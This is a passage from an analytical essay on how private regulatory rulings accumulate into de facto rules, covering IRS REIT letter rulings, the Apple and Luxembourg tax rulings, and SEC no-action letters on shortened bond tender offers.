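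Other advisers noted the rule but still drew lessons from the letters. Sutherland wrote that other taxpayers couldn't cite the data-centre letter, but that it indicated how the IRS might treat similar transactions. When the IRS approved ski-lift towers in 2015, a JD Supra article called the ruling unsurprising but "helpful guidance". Nareit, the industry's trade association, catalogued letters by type of asset in *Private Letter Rulings for Government Relations Committee Meeting Discussion*.

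When the IRS analysed real property in the tower, cable and rack letters, it cited only the statute, its regulations and published rulings, and never formally treated one private letter as authority for the next. Even so, the letters form sequences. The accounting firm EY (2019) described a ruling that year as the first on fibre systems leased to wireless carriers to go beyond the small cellular networks covered in earlier letters. EY (2020) described a cold-storage letter as the third on warehouses where customers share space and can't reach their own goods, and listed the rack letter as one of its predecessors.

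### The regulations of 2014 and 2016

In May 2014, before the IRS approved the racks, it and the Treasury proposed a new definition of real estate. They wrote that letter rulings were "not a substitute for published guidance". They also dropped the phrase about assets accessory to a business, because it left unclear whether business use alone disqualified a permanent structure. Under the new test, a permanent structure qualifies if it has a passive function, such as sheltering or supporting something, and fails if it has an active one, such as manufacturing. The agencies said this would not reclassify much property. They listed prewired modular racks, as well as display racks and shelves, among the items that would remain excluded.

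The final rules, in the IRS's *Definition of Real Estate Investment Trust Real Property* (2016), adopted most of what the private letters had accepted.

| Asset | Private letter | Treatment in the 2016 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission | 2007 | Towers and transmission lines listed as real property |
| Gas pipelines | 2009 | Pipelines listed; compressors excluded |
| Communications towers | 2011 | Listed |
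| Offshore platform | 2012 | Listed |
| Billboards | 2014, on rent | Listed if the owner makes the election |
| Fibre-optic cable | 2014 | Not named, but providing a conduit counts as a passive function |
| Storage racks | 2014 | Not named; decided case by case |
| Data centres | 2014 and 2015 | A worked example accepts built-in power, cooling and telecommunications systems |

The IRS even used some of the letters' reasoning in the rules. The proposal had treated transport as an active function, and commenters objected that railway tracks and tunnels help to transport things. In response, the IRS put providing "a conduit or a route" on the list of passive functions. It had been calling such assets passive conduits in private letters since 2007.

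The regulations also narrowed the definition in some respects. The 2009 letter had accepted a pipeline system that included compressor stations, but the IRS now analysed each part separately and excluded compressors because they push the gas along. By the same logic, the pumps in the 2010 storage terminal would be doubtful. The IRS also excluded solar panels that generate power for sale to others, licences to operate a casino, and service-related intangible assets that a company could separate from its property. It revoked any private letter that conflicted with the new rules, but only for the future.

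Three commenters called the proposal a substantial expansion of the definition. The IRS replied that the proposal generally clarified existing law. Either way, the regulations let every REIT rely on answers that only a few companies had been entitled to rely on before. The public also got a chance to comment, although several of the answers were years old by then.

### Casinos and the 2022 revocation

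The casino letter was important because it let an operating business separate itself from its own buildings. It did little to widen the definition of real estate, since a casino building plainly qualifies. DLA Piper's *IRS Partially Revokes Previously Issued Private Letter Ruling on Percentage Rent* (2022) describes the arrangement, which the IRS approved in 2012. A casino company moved its property into a new company without triggering tax and gave the new company's shares to its shareholders. The new company became a REIT and leased the casinos back. The operating company could presumably deduct the rent, so the profit it paid out as rent escaped corporate tax. Congress largely ended such spin-offs in December 2015.

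Part of the letter was about how the parties calculated the rent. A REIT may charge a percentage of a tenant's sales but not a share of its profit. Suppose a casino takes in $100 million and spends $70 million running the business. Rent of 4% of sales is $4 million whether or not costs rise, but rent based on the remaining $30 million falls when they do. Over the decades the IRS had let REITs subtract some items from sales before applying the percentage, including refunds, discounts and sales tax in 1978 and agency fees on billboards in 2020. DLA Piper acknowledges that such deductions can bring rent close to a share of profit.

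The casino lease adjusted the rent using a measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent. In February 2022 the IRS released a letter ruling which held that this was a measure of profit and revoked that part of the 2012 approval. An outsider would have struggled to find the problem earlier, because the IRS had removed the terms of the adjustments from the published text. The IRS said its earlier ruling no longer matched its current views, and did not accuse the company of misstating the facts.

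### New requests since 2025

In December 2025 the IRS approved rent from advertising displays for the fifth time, according to EY's *IRS rules REIT's income from leasing advertising space on outdoor displays* (2026). The company's displays included digital screens, and a very small part of its income came from short contracts. The fifth letter changed little, but the owner still wanted its own, which suggests that the no-precedent rule has some force. In May 2026 the trade association Nareit asked the IRS to turn the conclusions of certain other private letters into guidance that anyone could cite. In its submission, *Recommendations for 2026-27 IRS Priority Guidance Plan/Notice 2026-23* (2026), it argued that this would save the IRS from answering the same questions repeatedly.

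Nareit's top priority was data centres under construction. A developer pays deposits on equipment months before receiving it, and may then store it for weeks or months before installing it. The association wants the deposits to count as cash items and the uninstalled equipment as real property. It accepts that the law is unclear on both. For a REIT building its first data centre, the deposits and uninstalled equipment can be a large share of its assets, so it could fail the 75% test before the building is finished.

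The association's practical argument is reasonable, because most of the parts will soon be fixed in place. But permanent attachment is central to the 2016 definition, and the request would extend that definition to equipment not yet attached. The association also cited a presidential order to speed up the construction of AI data centres, but that is a policy argument and has no bearing on what counts as real property. The request is public, though, and unlike a private ruling, the answer would apply to everyone.

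### Erosion or sound application

The best defence of the letters is that the 1962 definition was general and the assets were new. Nobody writing a rule about buildings and grocery counters in 1962 could have had fibre-optic networks in mind, so somebody had to decide how it applied to them. Gonzalez and colleagues, writing for Skadden, argued that the IRS had interpreted the definition with "remarkable consistency and integrity". In their view, companies were converting because investors wanted high-yielding shares while interest rates were low, and their significant assets had always qualified. Congress had also made conversions easier by allowing taxable subsidiaries.

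The requests also helped the IRS find gaps in its rules. Alston & Bird thought the rack request and others had probably contributed to the 2014 proposal. If companies had relied on private legal opinions instead, the IRS might have learned about the gaps only through audits.

The defence works well for towers and pipelines, which closely resemble assets in the published rulings, but less well for the racks. Skadden conceded that the IRS had historically rejected some racks, and in 2013 the IRS was leaning towards rejecting Iron Mountain's. No published change in the law explains why it decided the other way a year later. The company may have supplied better facts in the meantime, since the letter refers to further correspondence.

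Refused and withdrawn requests would help show whether the IRS loosened the rule. If it had turned down racks like these and later approved them on the same facts, with no change in the law, then it had. Another test would be to give tax lawyers the companies' facts, the 1962 definition and the published rulings, but none of the private letters. If most of them classified the racks and cables as the IRS did, the letters were probably sound. If they agreed only after reading the earlier private letters, that would suggest precedent erosion.

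The corrections are weaker evidence. The exclusion of compressors in 2016 and the revocation in 2022 both went against taxpayers, which suggests that the original letters were too generous. But companies tend to withdraw requests that the IRS is likely to refuse, so there are few overly strict letters to correct. The 2013 working group had access to the IRS's own files and compared the letters with the older law, so its unpublished findings would be more useful than anything outsiders can infer from the approvals.

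## Apple in Ireland and the leaked Luxembourg tax rulings

The IRS had a reason to resist generous readings of "real estate", because every new REIT reduced US tax revenue. A small country ruling on a multinational's profits can have a reason to be generous. If the company earns most of those profits elsewhere, a favourable ruling mainly reduces other governments' revenue, while the small country gains jobs or a little tax it would not otherwise have had. Ireland was in roughly this position when it gave Apple rulings in 1991 and 2007, and so was Luxembourg when it approved the hundreds of rulings that journalists published in 2014.

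### Apple's proposal

Apple ran much of its business outside the Americas through Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe, two companies it incorporated in Ireland but managed from the United States. Irish law let such companies count as non-resident, and Ireland taxed non-resident companies only on the profits of their Irish branches. No other country treated the two companies as resident either. Any profit not assigned to the Irish branches went to "head offices" that had no premises or staff. Apple's tax bill therefore depended on how much profit Apple and the Irish tax authority, Irish Revenue, assigned to the branches.

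*Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1283* (2017) quotes Irish Revenue's notes of two meetings on this question. At the first, on 30 November 1990, Apple's tax adviser mentioned as background that Apple was the largest employer in the Cork area, with 1,000 direct employees and 500 more on subcontract. The adviser produced accounts for 1989 showing a profit of about $270 million on turnover of $751 million. He or she argued that this profit came from technology, marketing and manufacturing, and that only the manufacturing part belonged to the Irish branch. Apple would accept attributing $30–40 million of profit to the branch, or the whole profit in any year when it was less than that.

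Irish Revenue asked whether the figure had any basis. The adviser "confessed that there was no scientific basis" for it, but hoped it was large enough to look like a genuine offer.

By the second meeting, on 3 January 1991, the two sides were discussing a percentage of the branch's costs. Apple's offer came to 46%. The notes record an argument that this was far above the usual 10–15% for a cost centre, and a concession that the usual figure was meaningless in the computer industry. The two sides settled on 65% of costs up to a threshold of $60–70 million, and 20% of anything above it, "in order not to prohibit the expansion of the Irish operations". For a separate new company, which would only source raw materials, the adviser proposed 10% and the two sides agreed on 12.5%. Irish Revenue confirmed the terms on 29 January.

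Irish Revenue bargained with Apple, pushing the percentages up and insisting on full audited accounts when Apple offered only a schedule of costs. But the papers Ireland later gave the Commission included no study of what an independent company would have earned for the same work. The quoted notes also record no question about which country would tax the rest of the profit.

The adviser was fairly candid. The accounts made the offer look small, and the adviser even said that the company was clearly engaged in transfer pricing, meaning that its internal prices moved profit between its parts. Irish Revenue declined to take a view on that. Framing the talks around a percentage of Irish costs helped Apple more than concealment could have, because the $270 million then no longer affected the answer.

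### How the formula worked

Suppose the threshold was $65 million and the manufacturing branch had costs of $75 million, which is consistent with the notes. Its taxable profit, before allowances for equipment, was

0.65 × 65 + 0.20 × 10 = $44.25 million.

If costs doubled to $150 million, taxable profit rose only to $59.25 million. The formula did not include sales, and actual profit mattered only if it was lower than the formula's result.

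The company that sourced raw materials turned out to be far more important. It apparently became Apple Sales International, since the 1991 ruling used the same 12.5% for that company's predecessor. Apple Sales International later bought finished Apple products and sold them across Europe, the Middle East, India, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The 1991 ruling stayed in force for 16 years even though the business changed. In the United States, a company could have lost its ruling over such changes.

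Apple's adviser asked for new terms in a letter dated 16 May 2007, and Irish Revenue accepted them on 23 May. The taxable profit of Apple Sales International's branch became 10–15% of its operating costs, excluding materials and charges from other Apple companies (the Commission withheld the exact percentage). Apple Operations Europe got a similar formula plus 1–5% of its turnover, as a return on its manufacturing know-how. Neither letter explained the percentages.

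For 2012, Apple Sales International declared Irish trading income of €30–40 million. If the figure was €35 million and the mark-up 12.5%, the branch had costs of €280 million and owed about €4.4 million at Ireland's 12.5% tax rate. The company's whole profit that year was more than $35 billion. Its accounts for earlier years, in millions of dollars, show how the gap grew:

| Year | Profit before tax | Tax in the accounts | Tax as a share of profit | 12.5% of the whole profit |
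|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 165 | 2.1 | 1.3% | 21 |
| 2007 | 1,844 | 8.9 | 0.48% | 230 |
| 2008 | 3,127 | 14.9 | 0.48% | 391 |
| 2011 | 22,134 | 9.9 | 0.04% | 2,767 |

Between 2008 and 2011, profit rose sevenfold while tax fell by a third. The dispute was over whether all the profit belonged to the branch, and the last column shows the tax Ireland would have collected if it had.

### The Commission and the courts

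European Union state aid law forbids governments from favouring selected companies in ways that distort competition, and requires them to recover any unlawful benefit. In 2016 the Commission decided that the Apple rulings were unlawful aid. It reasoned that head offices without employees could not have managed the intellectual property behind Apple's profits, so those profits belonged to the Irish branches. Board minutes from 2009 to 2011 mostly record dividends, bank authorisations and powers of attorney.

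Ireland and Apple answered that staff of the parent company, Apple Inc., made the important decisions in the United States, and that Ireland could tax only what the branches earned. Both submitted expert studies to support the old formulas. Apple's first study dates from 2014 and Ireland's from 2016, so Irish Revenue could not have relied on either when it ruled.

In 2020 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decision. It criticised the rulings as incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The European Commission Prevails in its Apple State Aid Action Against Ireland* explains that the court nevertheless held that the Commission had not proved a selective advantage. Even if a ruling was badly reasoned, the figure it reached might still have been defensible.

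On 10 September 2024, the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in *Commission v Ireland* and upheld the Commission's decision. The Court held that Irish law required comparing each branch with the head office of the same company. Work by Apple Inc.'s employees in California did not count as work by the Irish companies' head offices. Since those head offices had nobody to manage the intellectual property, the profits from it belonged to the branches.

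Apple had avoided approximately €13 billion in tax, according to the law firm Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024). Ireland said it would collect about €14.1 billion, including interest, from an escrow account that had held the money for most of a decade, according to Anderson, Baeten and colleagues (2024), in *Your Homework Will Be Graded*. Recovery could go back only ten years from the Commission's first inquiry in 2013, so Apple kept the benefit from earlier years.

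Apple lost the protection of its tax rulings even though the case did not depend on any false statement to Irish Revenue. The IRS generally protects taxpayers who rely on a ruling in good faith, but Irish Revenue could not do so because it had no power to waive EU law.

### Fiat, Amazon and Engie

The European Commission accepted in its 2016 announcement that tax rulings as such are "perfectly legal". A ruling becomes state aid if it treats a company better than the country's normal rules would. The Commission lost three cases about Luxembourg rulings because it compared them with the wrong rules.

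| Company and year of judgment | What Luxembourg approved | Tax at stake | Why the Commission lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat, 2022 | The taxable profit of a company that lent money to the rest of the group | €20–30 million | It applied its own version of the arm's-length principle, which asks what independent companies would have agreed, instead of Luxembourg's |
| Amazon, 2023 | A royalty that moved European profits to an untaxed partnership | About €250 million | It relied on international guidelines without showing that Luxembourg law had adopted them |
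| Engie, 2023 | Loans whose cost one company deducted while another received the matching income tax-free | About €120 million | Luxembourg law did not make the exemption depend on whether the other company had paid tax |

The Apple judgment kept this approach. Eubelius notes that the Court confirmed that member states are free to define taxable income, and found that Ireland had misapplied its own law. A country may therefore exempt a type of income, or leave a gap in its rules, and confirm in a ruling that a company benefits, but it may not give one company a result that its own law does not allow. A ruling can pass this test more easily in a country with vague tax law, because it is harder to prove that the ruling departed from that law.

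### How Luxembourg approved its rulings

In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published 548 documents on the Luxembourg tax affairs of 340 multinationals, including Pepsi, IKEA and FedEx. The documents came from Antoine Deltour, a former auditor at the accounting firm PwC. A smaller batch published in December covered 33 companies and included work by advisers other than PwC.

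Marian (2017), in *The State Administration of International Tax Avoidance*, analysed 172 of the rulings, dated between 2003 and 2010. PwC had submitted the requests for all but two of them. A typical request described the transactions, attached contracts and valuations, and explained how the adviser thought Luxembourg law applied. The tax office replied with a stamp or a one-page letter. It approved every request in the sample exactly as written and added no analysis. According to Marian, it also did not ask for information that was obviously missing.

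Luxembourg may still have refused some requests. The documents came from the client files of one adviser, PwC, which might never have sent a written request after an informal refusal. Marian accepts that the sample cannot represent all Luxembourg rulings, but argues that it shows common practice because PwC was the country's largest tax adviser.

One official, Marius Kohl, signed most of Luxembourg's rulings, and his office reportedly had about 50 employees. Luxembourg issued thousands of rulings within several years (Lederman 2024, *The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven*), so he can't have spent long on most of them. The OECD later counted cross-border rulings issued between 2010 and March 2016. It found 1,922 in Luxembourg, 2,204 in the Netherlands, 599 in the United Kingdom, 114 in the United States and 30 in Germany. These figures are rough and cover only certain types of ruling, and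 an earlier count for Luxembourg was 5,600.

Luxembourg's ordinary corporate tax rate was about 29%, so companies needed rulings that reduced their taxable profit. Many set up a Luxembourg company to borrow from one part of the group and lend to another. A 1989 circular, which Luxembourg later withdrew, accepted a taxable profit of 0.25% of the loans, or 0.125% if collateral covered the risk. On a €1 billion loan, the lower figure gives a taxable profit of €1.25 million and tax of about €362,000. Marian found margins as low as 0.015625%, an eighth of the lowest figure in the published guidance, which would reduce the tax to about €45,000. This looks like precedent erosion, though we can't tell from one ruling whether Luxembourg reached that margin step by step.

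Some structures also used an instrument that counted as debt in Luxembourg and as shares in the parent company's country. The Luxembourg company deducted its payments as interest, and the parent received them as tax-free dividends. The ruling guaranteed the tax treatment in Luxembourg.

Luxembourg had a lot to gain by agreeing. Lederman cites a local tax expert's estimate that the structures Kohl approved produced up to 80% of the country's €1.5 billion in annual corporate tax. The tax office charged nothing for a ruling and kept it confidential, while advisers reportedly charged about €50,000. Scrutiny and the risk of refusal, which usually deter companies from seeking a ruling, hardly applied.

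### The firms' tax rates before and after

*Tax Avoidance through Advance Tax Rulings* (Huesecken and Overesch, 2019) used the leak to estimate how much tax the companies saved. An earlier version, in *Challenges in Identifying Effects and Determinants of Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hüsecken, 2017), sets out the method in detail. The sample included the 136 companies with leaked rulings for which financial data were available, and a comparison group of 5,638 multinationals from the same countries. The analysis measured each company's worldwide tax expense as a percentage of its profit before tax, in profitable years between 2000 and 2014. It compared each company with itself over time, and allowed for general trends and for changes in size, profitability and debt.

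In the year after its first leaked ruling, a company's tax rate fell by about 4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The average rate was 28%, so the fall was about a seventh of the tax bill. The fall averaged 1.9 points over three years and 1.6 points over all later years, though the 1.6-point fall could have been chance. When the researchers instead matched 70 of the companies with 303 similar ones, they found a fall of 3.4 points.

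The first-year drop seems real, but its cause is less clear. A company usually gets a ruling because it is about to set up a new tax structure, so the study measures the combined effect of the ruling and the structure. It can't show how many companies would have gone ahead without official approval. Matching companies on size and profitability doesn't account for a decision, made that same year, to cut taxes. A test that dated each ruling two years early still showed a fall of 1.9 points, although it was not statistically significant. Most of the rulings also date from 2009 and 2010, when the financial crisis was disrupting profits.

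Other problems could make the estimate too low. Companies in the comparison group may have had secret rulings of their own, as Hüsecken acknowledges, and a company's first leaked ruling may not have been its first ruling.

### The case for the rulings

Luxembourg's finance ministry said that its rulings complied with national, European and international law and gave companies the legal certainty they legitimately sought. The Fiat, Amazon and Engie judgments support the ministry's claim of legality for those three companies. Jean-Claude Juncker, who had been finance minister and then prime minister when the leaked rulings were issued, blamed the low tax bills on insufficient harmonisation of European tax laws. Marian rejects this explanation and argues that Luxembourg used the rulings to create differences between tax systems that would not otherwise have existed.

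Ireland had a stronger claim than Luxembourg to have attracted real business. Apple's two Irish branches had about 1,500 full-time staff in 2004 and about 2,500 in 2011, while many of the Luxembourg companies did little except pass money on. But the Irish figures don't show that Apple would have left without the rulings. Ireland also saw the Commission's case as an attack on its sovereignty, according to *Apple and Tax*, an article on SCL's technology law site.

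The more general argument for advance rulings is that companies invest more when they know what tax they will owe. Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2016), in *Boon or Bane?*, examined this with a theoretical model in which the tax authority anticipates how investors will reason. In some cases the authority's best fee was so high that no firm would ask for a ruling, so offering rulings need not increase investment.

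A company with a ruling from one country can also still face tax challenges in others. *Tax planning through advanced tax rulings*, a later study of the leaked documents, found no significant link between having a ruling and a company's overall tax risk. Companies that had to report doubtful tax positions in their accounts reported larger ones after requesting a ruling, which suggests they expected challenges from countries the ruling did not bind.

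### Sharing rulings across borders

Before the leaks, a tax authority often knew only how its own country treated an arrangement. The authority in the parent company's country might see a dividend without knowing that Luxembourg had treated the same payment as interest. In 2015 the OECD agreed that authorities should send each other summaries of certain rulings, including those on prices within a corporate group, the profits of foreign branches and companies that pass money through. An authority that receives a summary can ask for more information. Exchanges of older rulings began in 2016. A separate EU directive required member states to exchange cross-border rulings automatically from 2017.

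The public still can't read the rulings. Lederman argues that governments should publish them with identifying details removed, as the IRS does. The exchanges also depend partly on the companies. Luxembourg had so many old rulings that it asked taxpayers and their advisers to fill in the summary forms. Its staff reviewed the forms and wrote a summary only if the taxpayer or adviser hadn't.

Requests to Luxembourg for tax rulings appear to have collapsed. In 2021 its government reported about 11,500 exchanges of rulings with other countries since 2016. About 10,600 of these concerned rulings from before 2016, leaving around 900 for more than five years of newer rulings. One ruling can count as several exchanges if it goes to several countries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

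The exchange of rulings cannot be the only cause, since the Netherlands had to share its rulings too and saw a much smaller decline. The Netherlands issued 214 relevant rulings in 2017, compared with an average of at least 350 a year between 2010 and early 2016. Lederman attributes Luxembourg's earlier success to secrecy, an accommodating tax office and companies' trust that the government would keep its word. All three weakened at about the same time. The leaks ended the secrecy, a formal procedure replaced the informal one, and the Commission's investigations showed that a signed ruling might not last.

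Some companies may have switched from formal ruling requests to informal ones. In 2021 journalists alleged, in reports known as LuxLetters, that Luxembourg had begun to give assurances outside its official ruling procedure. Tax authorities exchange only what they record as rulings, so if the allegation is true, these requests would be missing from the official count and other countries would not learn of them.

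## How SEC staff letters grew into general rules

Unlike Luxembourg, which kept its tax rulings secret, the SEC publishes its staff's no-action letters. A firm can read what the staff told a competitor and then follow the same plan without asking. In 1986 a bank asked whether companies could give bondholders less than the 20 business days an SEC rule required to consider a buyback offer. Forty years later, any company that meets a list of conditions can close such an offer after five business days.

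### How a request works

A firm's lawyer often begins by phoning SEC staff. They will discuss the law in general terms, and may warn that a plan is unacceptable, but they approve a plan only in answer to a written request that names the company and gives all the material facts. The request can also include a legal argument. Staff then give the no-action assurance for those facts, refuse it, or decline to answer. A favourable reply doesn't necessarily mean that staff accept the lawyer's reasoning. In 1990, for example, they gave the investment bank Salomon Brothers the assurance it wanted "without necessarily agreeing with all of your analysis".

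Haag and Keller note in *Honored in the Breach* (2012) that months of discussion can come before the final letter, and that the SEC never publishes it. The firm may therefore have adjusted its request to what the staff would accept before the public sees it.

The fullest account of how staff handled requests is Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters* (1972), which drew on his study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. A staff attorney compared the stated facts with the company's SEC filings, looked for past violations and drafted a reply. A senior lawyer then reviewed the draft and reversed its conclusion in 30–40% of cases.

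Staff seldom asked applicants for proof, though they might want a doctor's certificate from a shareholder who said illness had forced a sale, or a cancelled cheque showing when somebody bought the shares. The facts in a request hardly ever conflicted with the company's filings. This is weak evidence that applicants were honest, because the filings usually couldn't show how a shareholder had acquired stock from another private owner. Lockhart also found that applicants seldom mentioned pending enforcement proceedings or their own connection to them, though many may have had none to mention. The SEC held private lawyers to a higher standard, warning that their opinions were "worthless" if the facts turned out to be wrong.

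### Why so many people asked

In 1968 the staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reported that they wrote about 5,000 no-action letters a year, roughly 80% of the agency's total. Most of the requests came from shareholders who had acquired stock privately and wanted to sell it without the expense of registering it. The answer often depended on whether the shareholder had bought the stock as an investment or to resell it to the public. Staff couldn't observe past intentions, so they inferred them from evidence such as how long the shareholder had held the stock.

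About 40% of the replies in a sample of 351 from early 1969 were unfavourable, and many shareholders could have sold without the SEC noticing. One would expect these shareholders to have avoided asking the SEC for the same reasons that taxpayers avoid requesting rulings.

Many brokers refused to handle doubtful stock unless the shareholder produced a no-action letter or an opinion from a lawyer the broker trusted, so a shareholder who did not ask the SEC for a letter might be unable to sell. Brokers were cautious because the SEC could suspend them for improperly selling unregistered stock. Between the 1966 and 1969 fiscal years, it brought disciplinary proceedings against 489 individuals in the securities business. It also told brokers not to simply trust the opinion of a seller's lawyer, and its investigators were likely to ask why the file on a large, questionable sale contained no letter.

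The SEC decided to publish its letters in October 1970, and they became guidance for everyone else. Staff still warn in each letter that different facts might lead to a different answer. But they have refused requests that raise no new legal issue, which leaves later firms to rely on the old letters. In 1991, SEC commissioner Edward Fleischman called this a "kind of institutional schizophrenia". Courts disagree about how much weight the letters deserve, and according to Haag and Keller, no court had held itself bound by one.

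### Shorter offers for bonds

In a tender offer, a buyer invites all the holders of a security to sell at a stated price by a deadline. Companies often use tender offers to retire bonds before they fall due, for example when interest rates have dropped and they can borrow more cheaply. An SEC rule requires every tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. If the price changes, the offer must stay open for at least ten business days after the change.

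Bonds were exempt from these periods until 1 March 1986. Less than two weeks after the exemption ended, SEC staff told Salomon Brothers that they would not recommend enforcement against offers for non-convertible bonds (bonds that holders can't exchange for shares) that stayed open for only seven to ten calendar days. Salomon, which managed such offers, had argued that bond prices move with interest rates, so if rates rose during a long offer, many more holders would sell than the company had planned for, and if rates fell, too few would. Staff repeated this explanation in their reply and also accepted that individual investors would be no more likely to take part if they had 20 business days.

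The company had to offer cash for every bond in the series, open the offer to all holders and give them a reasonable chance to respond. It could not make the offer in response to a rival one. Goldman Sachs, First Boston, Kidder Peabody and Shearson Lehman obtained almost identical letters by the end of the year.

Haag and Keller object that staff were not interpreting anything. Staff can explain which statements are "misleading" under a rule that prohibits them, but a requirement of 20 business days leaves nothing to explain. A company that followed the Salomon letter broke the rule, knowing that the SEC would almost certainly do nothing about it. Banks managing these offers want a formal opinion from the company's lawyers that the deal complies with the law, and by professional custom a no-action letter does not count as law. A law firm that refused to give the opinion could lose the client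 to a less strict one. Haag was a partner at Jones Day, which later joined a request for new relief, so he had a professional interest in the problem, but his legal point still seems right.

In 1990 Salomon asked about the other time limit. It wanted companies to be able to offer a price based on the yield on US government bonds plus a fixed margin. Suppose a bond will pay $1,050 in a year. If the government yield is 4% and the margin 0.5%, the company offers 1,050 ÷ 1.045, or about $1,004.78. If the yield rises to 4.5%, the price falls to $1,000. Read strictly, the rule would restart the ten-day period every time the price changed, so the offer could never close. Staff allowed the new pricing but restricted the relief to investment-grade bonds, which credit-rating agencies consider unlikely to default, a limit the 1986 letters did not have.

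Merrill Lynch got permission in 1993 for prices that moved throughout the day. In 1999 Goldman Sachs and two Brazilian institutions obtained a written exception to the rating limit for the bonds of about 100 Brazilian companies. They mentioned in their request that staff had already agreed in unpublished conversations to the new pricing for some lower-rated bonds.

### The 2015 letter

On 23 January 2015, SEC staff replaced the 1986 letters with one that covered non-convertible bonds of any rating, including the high-yield bonds of riskier companies. Jones Day's *SEC Permits Abbreviated Tender and Exchange Offers* (2015) describes the applicants as a group of law firms representing issuers, investment banks and investors. The Credit Roundtable, an association of large bond investors, took part in the talks, according to Davis Polk's *New Procedures for Shortened Debt Tender Offers; Relief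 Extended to High-Yield Debt* (2015).

In return, companies had to keep the offer open for five business days, starting with a press release before 10 a.m. Under the earlier seven-day period, they had sometimes launched an offer minutes before midnight to use up a day, or counted weekends and holidays. Bondholders could change their minds while the offer was open. A company in default or insolvency proceedings could not use the short period.

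The 2015 letter also prohibited two ways of pressuring bondholders to sell. The first was the exit consent, in which everyone who sells also votes to weaken the protections in the remaining bonds. If holders of 60% of the bonds accept, holders of the other 40% may be left with a worse investment, so each holder has a reason to sell even at a poor price. The second was paying for the buyback with new debt that ranked ahead of the remaining bonds.

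### The 2026 order

SEC staff initiated the next change. Cahill's *SEC Issues New Exemptive Order Updating Governing Five Business Day Tender Offers* (2026) recounts a January 2026 call between SEC staff and lawyers at Cahill, the law firm that had received the 2015 letter. Staff asked the firm to propose changes that would make the relief "more user-friendly to issuers", with input from its investment-bank clients and other law firms. The order of 30 June addressed every change the firm proposed.

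The rating limit had already been removed in 2015, so this order mainly widened the types of deal that qualify. A company may now offer to buy part of a series rather than all of it, as long as it buys proportionally from everyone who wants to sell. It may also ask sellers to agree to amend the bonds' terms, known as an exit consent, if the amendment needs no more than a simple majority. Cahill says this covers most changes to the bonds' protective terms. The order also removed the ban on financing the offer with senior debt. New bonds offered in exchange for old ones now need only be "substantially similar" to them. The 2015 letter had required them to be identical in all material respects apart from terms such as interest and maturity.

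Only institutions and certain foreign investors can take part in such an exchange. In 2015 staff required a cash alternative for everyone else. The new order drops that requirement, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that excluded investors may have to keep their old bonds.

| Year | Who asked | What staff relaxed | What staff added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Salomon Brothers, then four other banks | 20 business days became 7–10 calendar days | Cash offers only, for every bond in the series |
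| 1990 | Salomon Brothers | Prices could follow government yields without restarting the clock | Investment-grade rating |
| 1993 | Merrill Lynch | Prices could move during the day | Live price information and records of each sale |
| 2015 | Law firms for issuers, banks and investors | Any credit rating; some exchanges for new bonds | Five full business days; no exit consents or senior financing |
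| 2026 | Cahill, with banks and other law firms, at the staff's invitation | Partial offers, most exit consents, senior financing; no cash alternative | Proportional purchases in partial offers |

Investors, by contrast, had warned the SEC against shortening the time for decisions, in a Credit Roundtable letter summarised by Distante (2026) in *Credit Roundtable Proposes Changes to Rule 14E for Debt Tender Offers*. News of an offer passes through a clearing house and an institution's back office before it reaches the person who decides, and custodian banks set their own early deadlines, so that person may have as little as one business day left in a five-day offer. The association suggested a minimum of ten business days for standard offers. It also said the SEC could drop an old requirement to accept late delivery of bonds, because electronic systems had made it unnecessary.

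The SEC dropped the late-delivery requirement but also shortened the notice required for a price change. Under the 2015 letter, an offer had to stay open for five business days after the announcement. A company can now announce a new price on the morning of the third business day before the deadline. An investor with one day to decide could also face an exit consent and new debt ranking ahead of the old bonds, and might not be able to sell all their bonds in a partial offer.

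This looks like precedent erosion. In 2015 investors accepted short offers for riskier bonds together with a set of protections, and in 2026 the staff started from the 2015 letter and removed several of those protections. The original reason for short offers has weakened too. In 1986 the staff justified them by the differences between bonds and shares, but in April 2026 they halved the minimum period for some share offers to ten business days, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC Cuts Minimum Tender Offer Period in Half for Equity Securities* (2026) reports. They cited technology and exposure to market movements.

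The changes may still have been sensible. Communication is much faster than in 1986, and scholars cited by Haag and Keller found that supposedly coercive bond offers had little coercive effect. High-yield investors are mostly sophisticated institutions that can resist a bad offer. Settling the matter would require comparing the prices that holders accepted in short and long offers by similar companies, especially offers with exit consents.

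The order did fix the legal problem. Gibson Dunn's *New Exemptive Order Modernizes and Significantly Expands Abbreviated Five-Business Day Non-Convertible Debt* (2026) explains that the order is a formal exemption that, unlike a no-action letter, protects compliant companies from claims that they broke the time limits. Before the order, companies had relied on the staff's promise for 40 years.

### Exxon Capital and the proxy advisers

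A second line of letters changed how companies sell bonds. A company can sell bonds privately to large investors without registering them with the SEC, but those investors can't resell them freely. In 1988 SEC staff told Exxon Capital, a financing arm of Exxon, that it could swap such bonds for identical registered ones. Holders could resell the new bonds without giving buyers a prospectus, provided they had acquired the bonds in the ordinary course of business and had no arrangement to distribute them.

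Letters to Morgan Stanley in 1991 and the law firm Shearman & Sterling in 1993 built on this answer, and high-yield issuers came to use the same method to raise money at once and deal with registration later. In 1998 the Commission proposed to end the practice as part of a large reform of securities offerings, but it never adopted the reform, and the letters stayed in place.

In both bond cases the applicants wanted faster or cheaper deals, and the staff's answer mostly affected people in the same market. Two letters from 2004 had wider effects. A new SEC rule required investment advisers to vote their clients' shares in the clients' best interest. The Commission had indicated that an adviser with a conflict of interest could address it by following the recommendations of an independent third party. This benefited proxy advisers, firms that sell recommendations on how to vote at shareholder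 meetings.

But some proxy advisers also wanted to sell advice to the companies holding those meetings. Egan-Jones asked whether a proxy adviser with this kind of income could still count as independent, and staff answered that the income alone generally wouldn't disqualify it. A few months later, staff told Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which had such a consulting business, that investment advisers could review its general procedures instead of examining its conflicts vote by vote.

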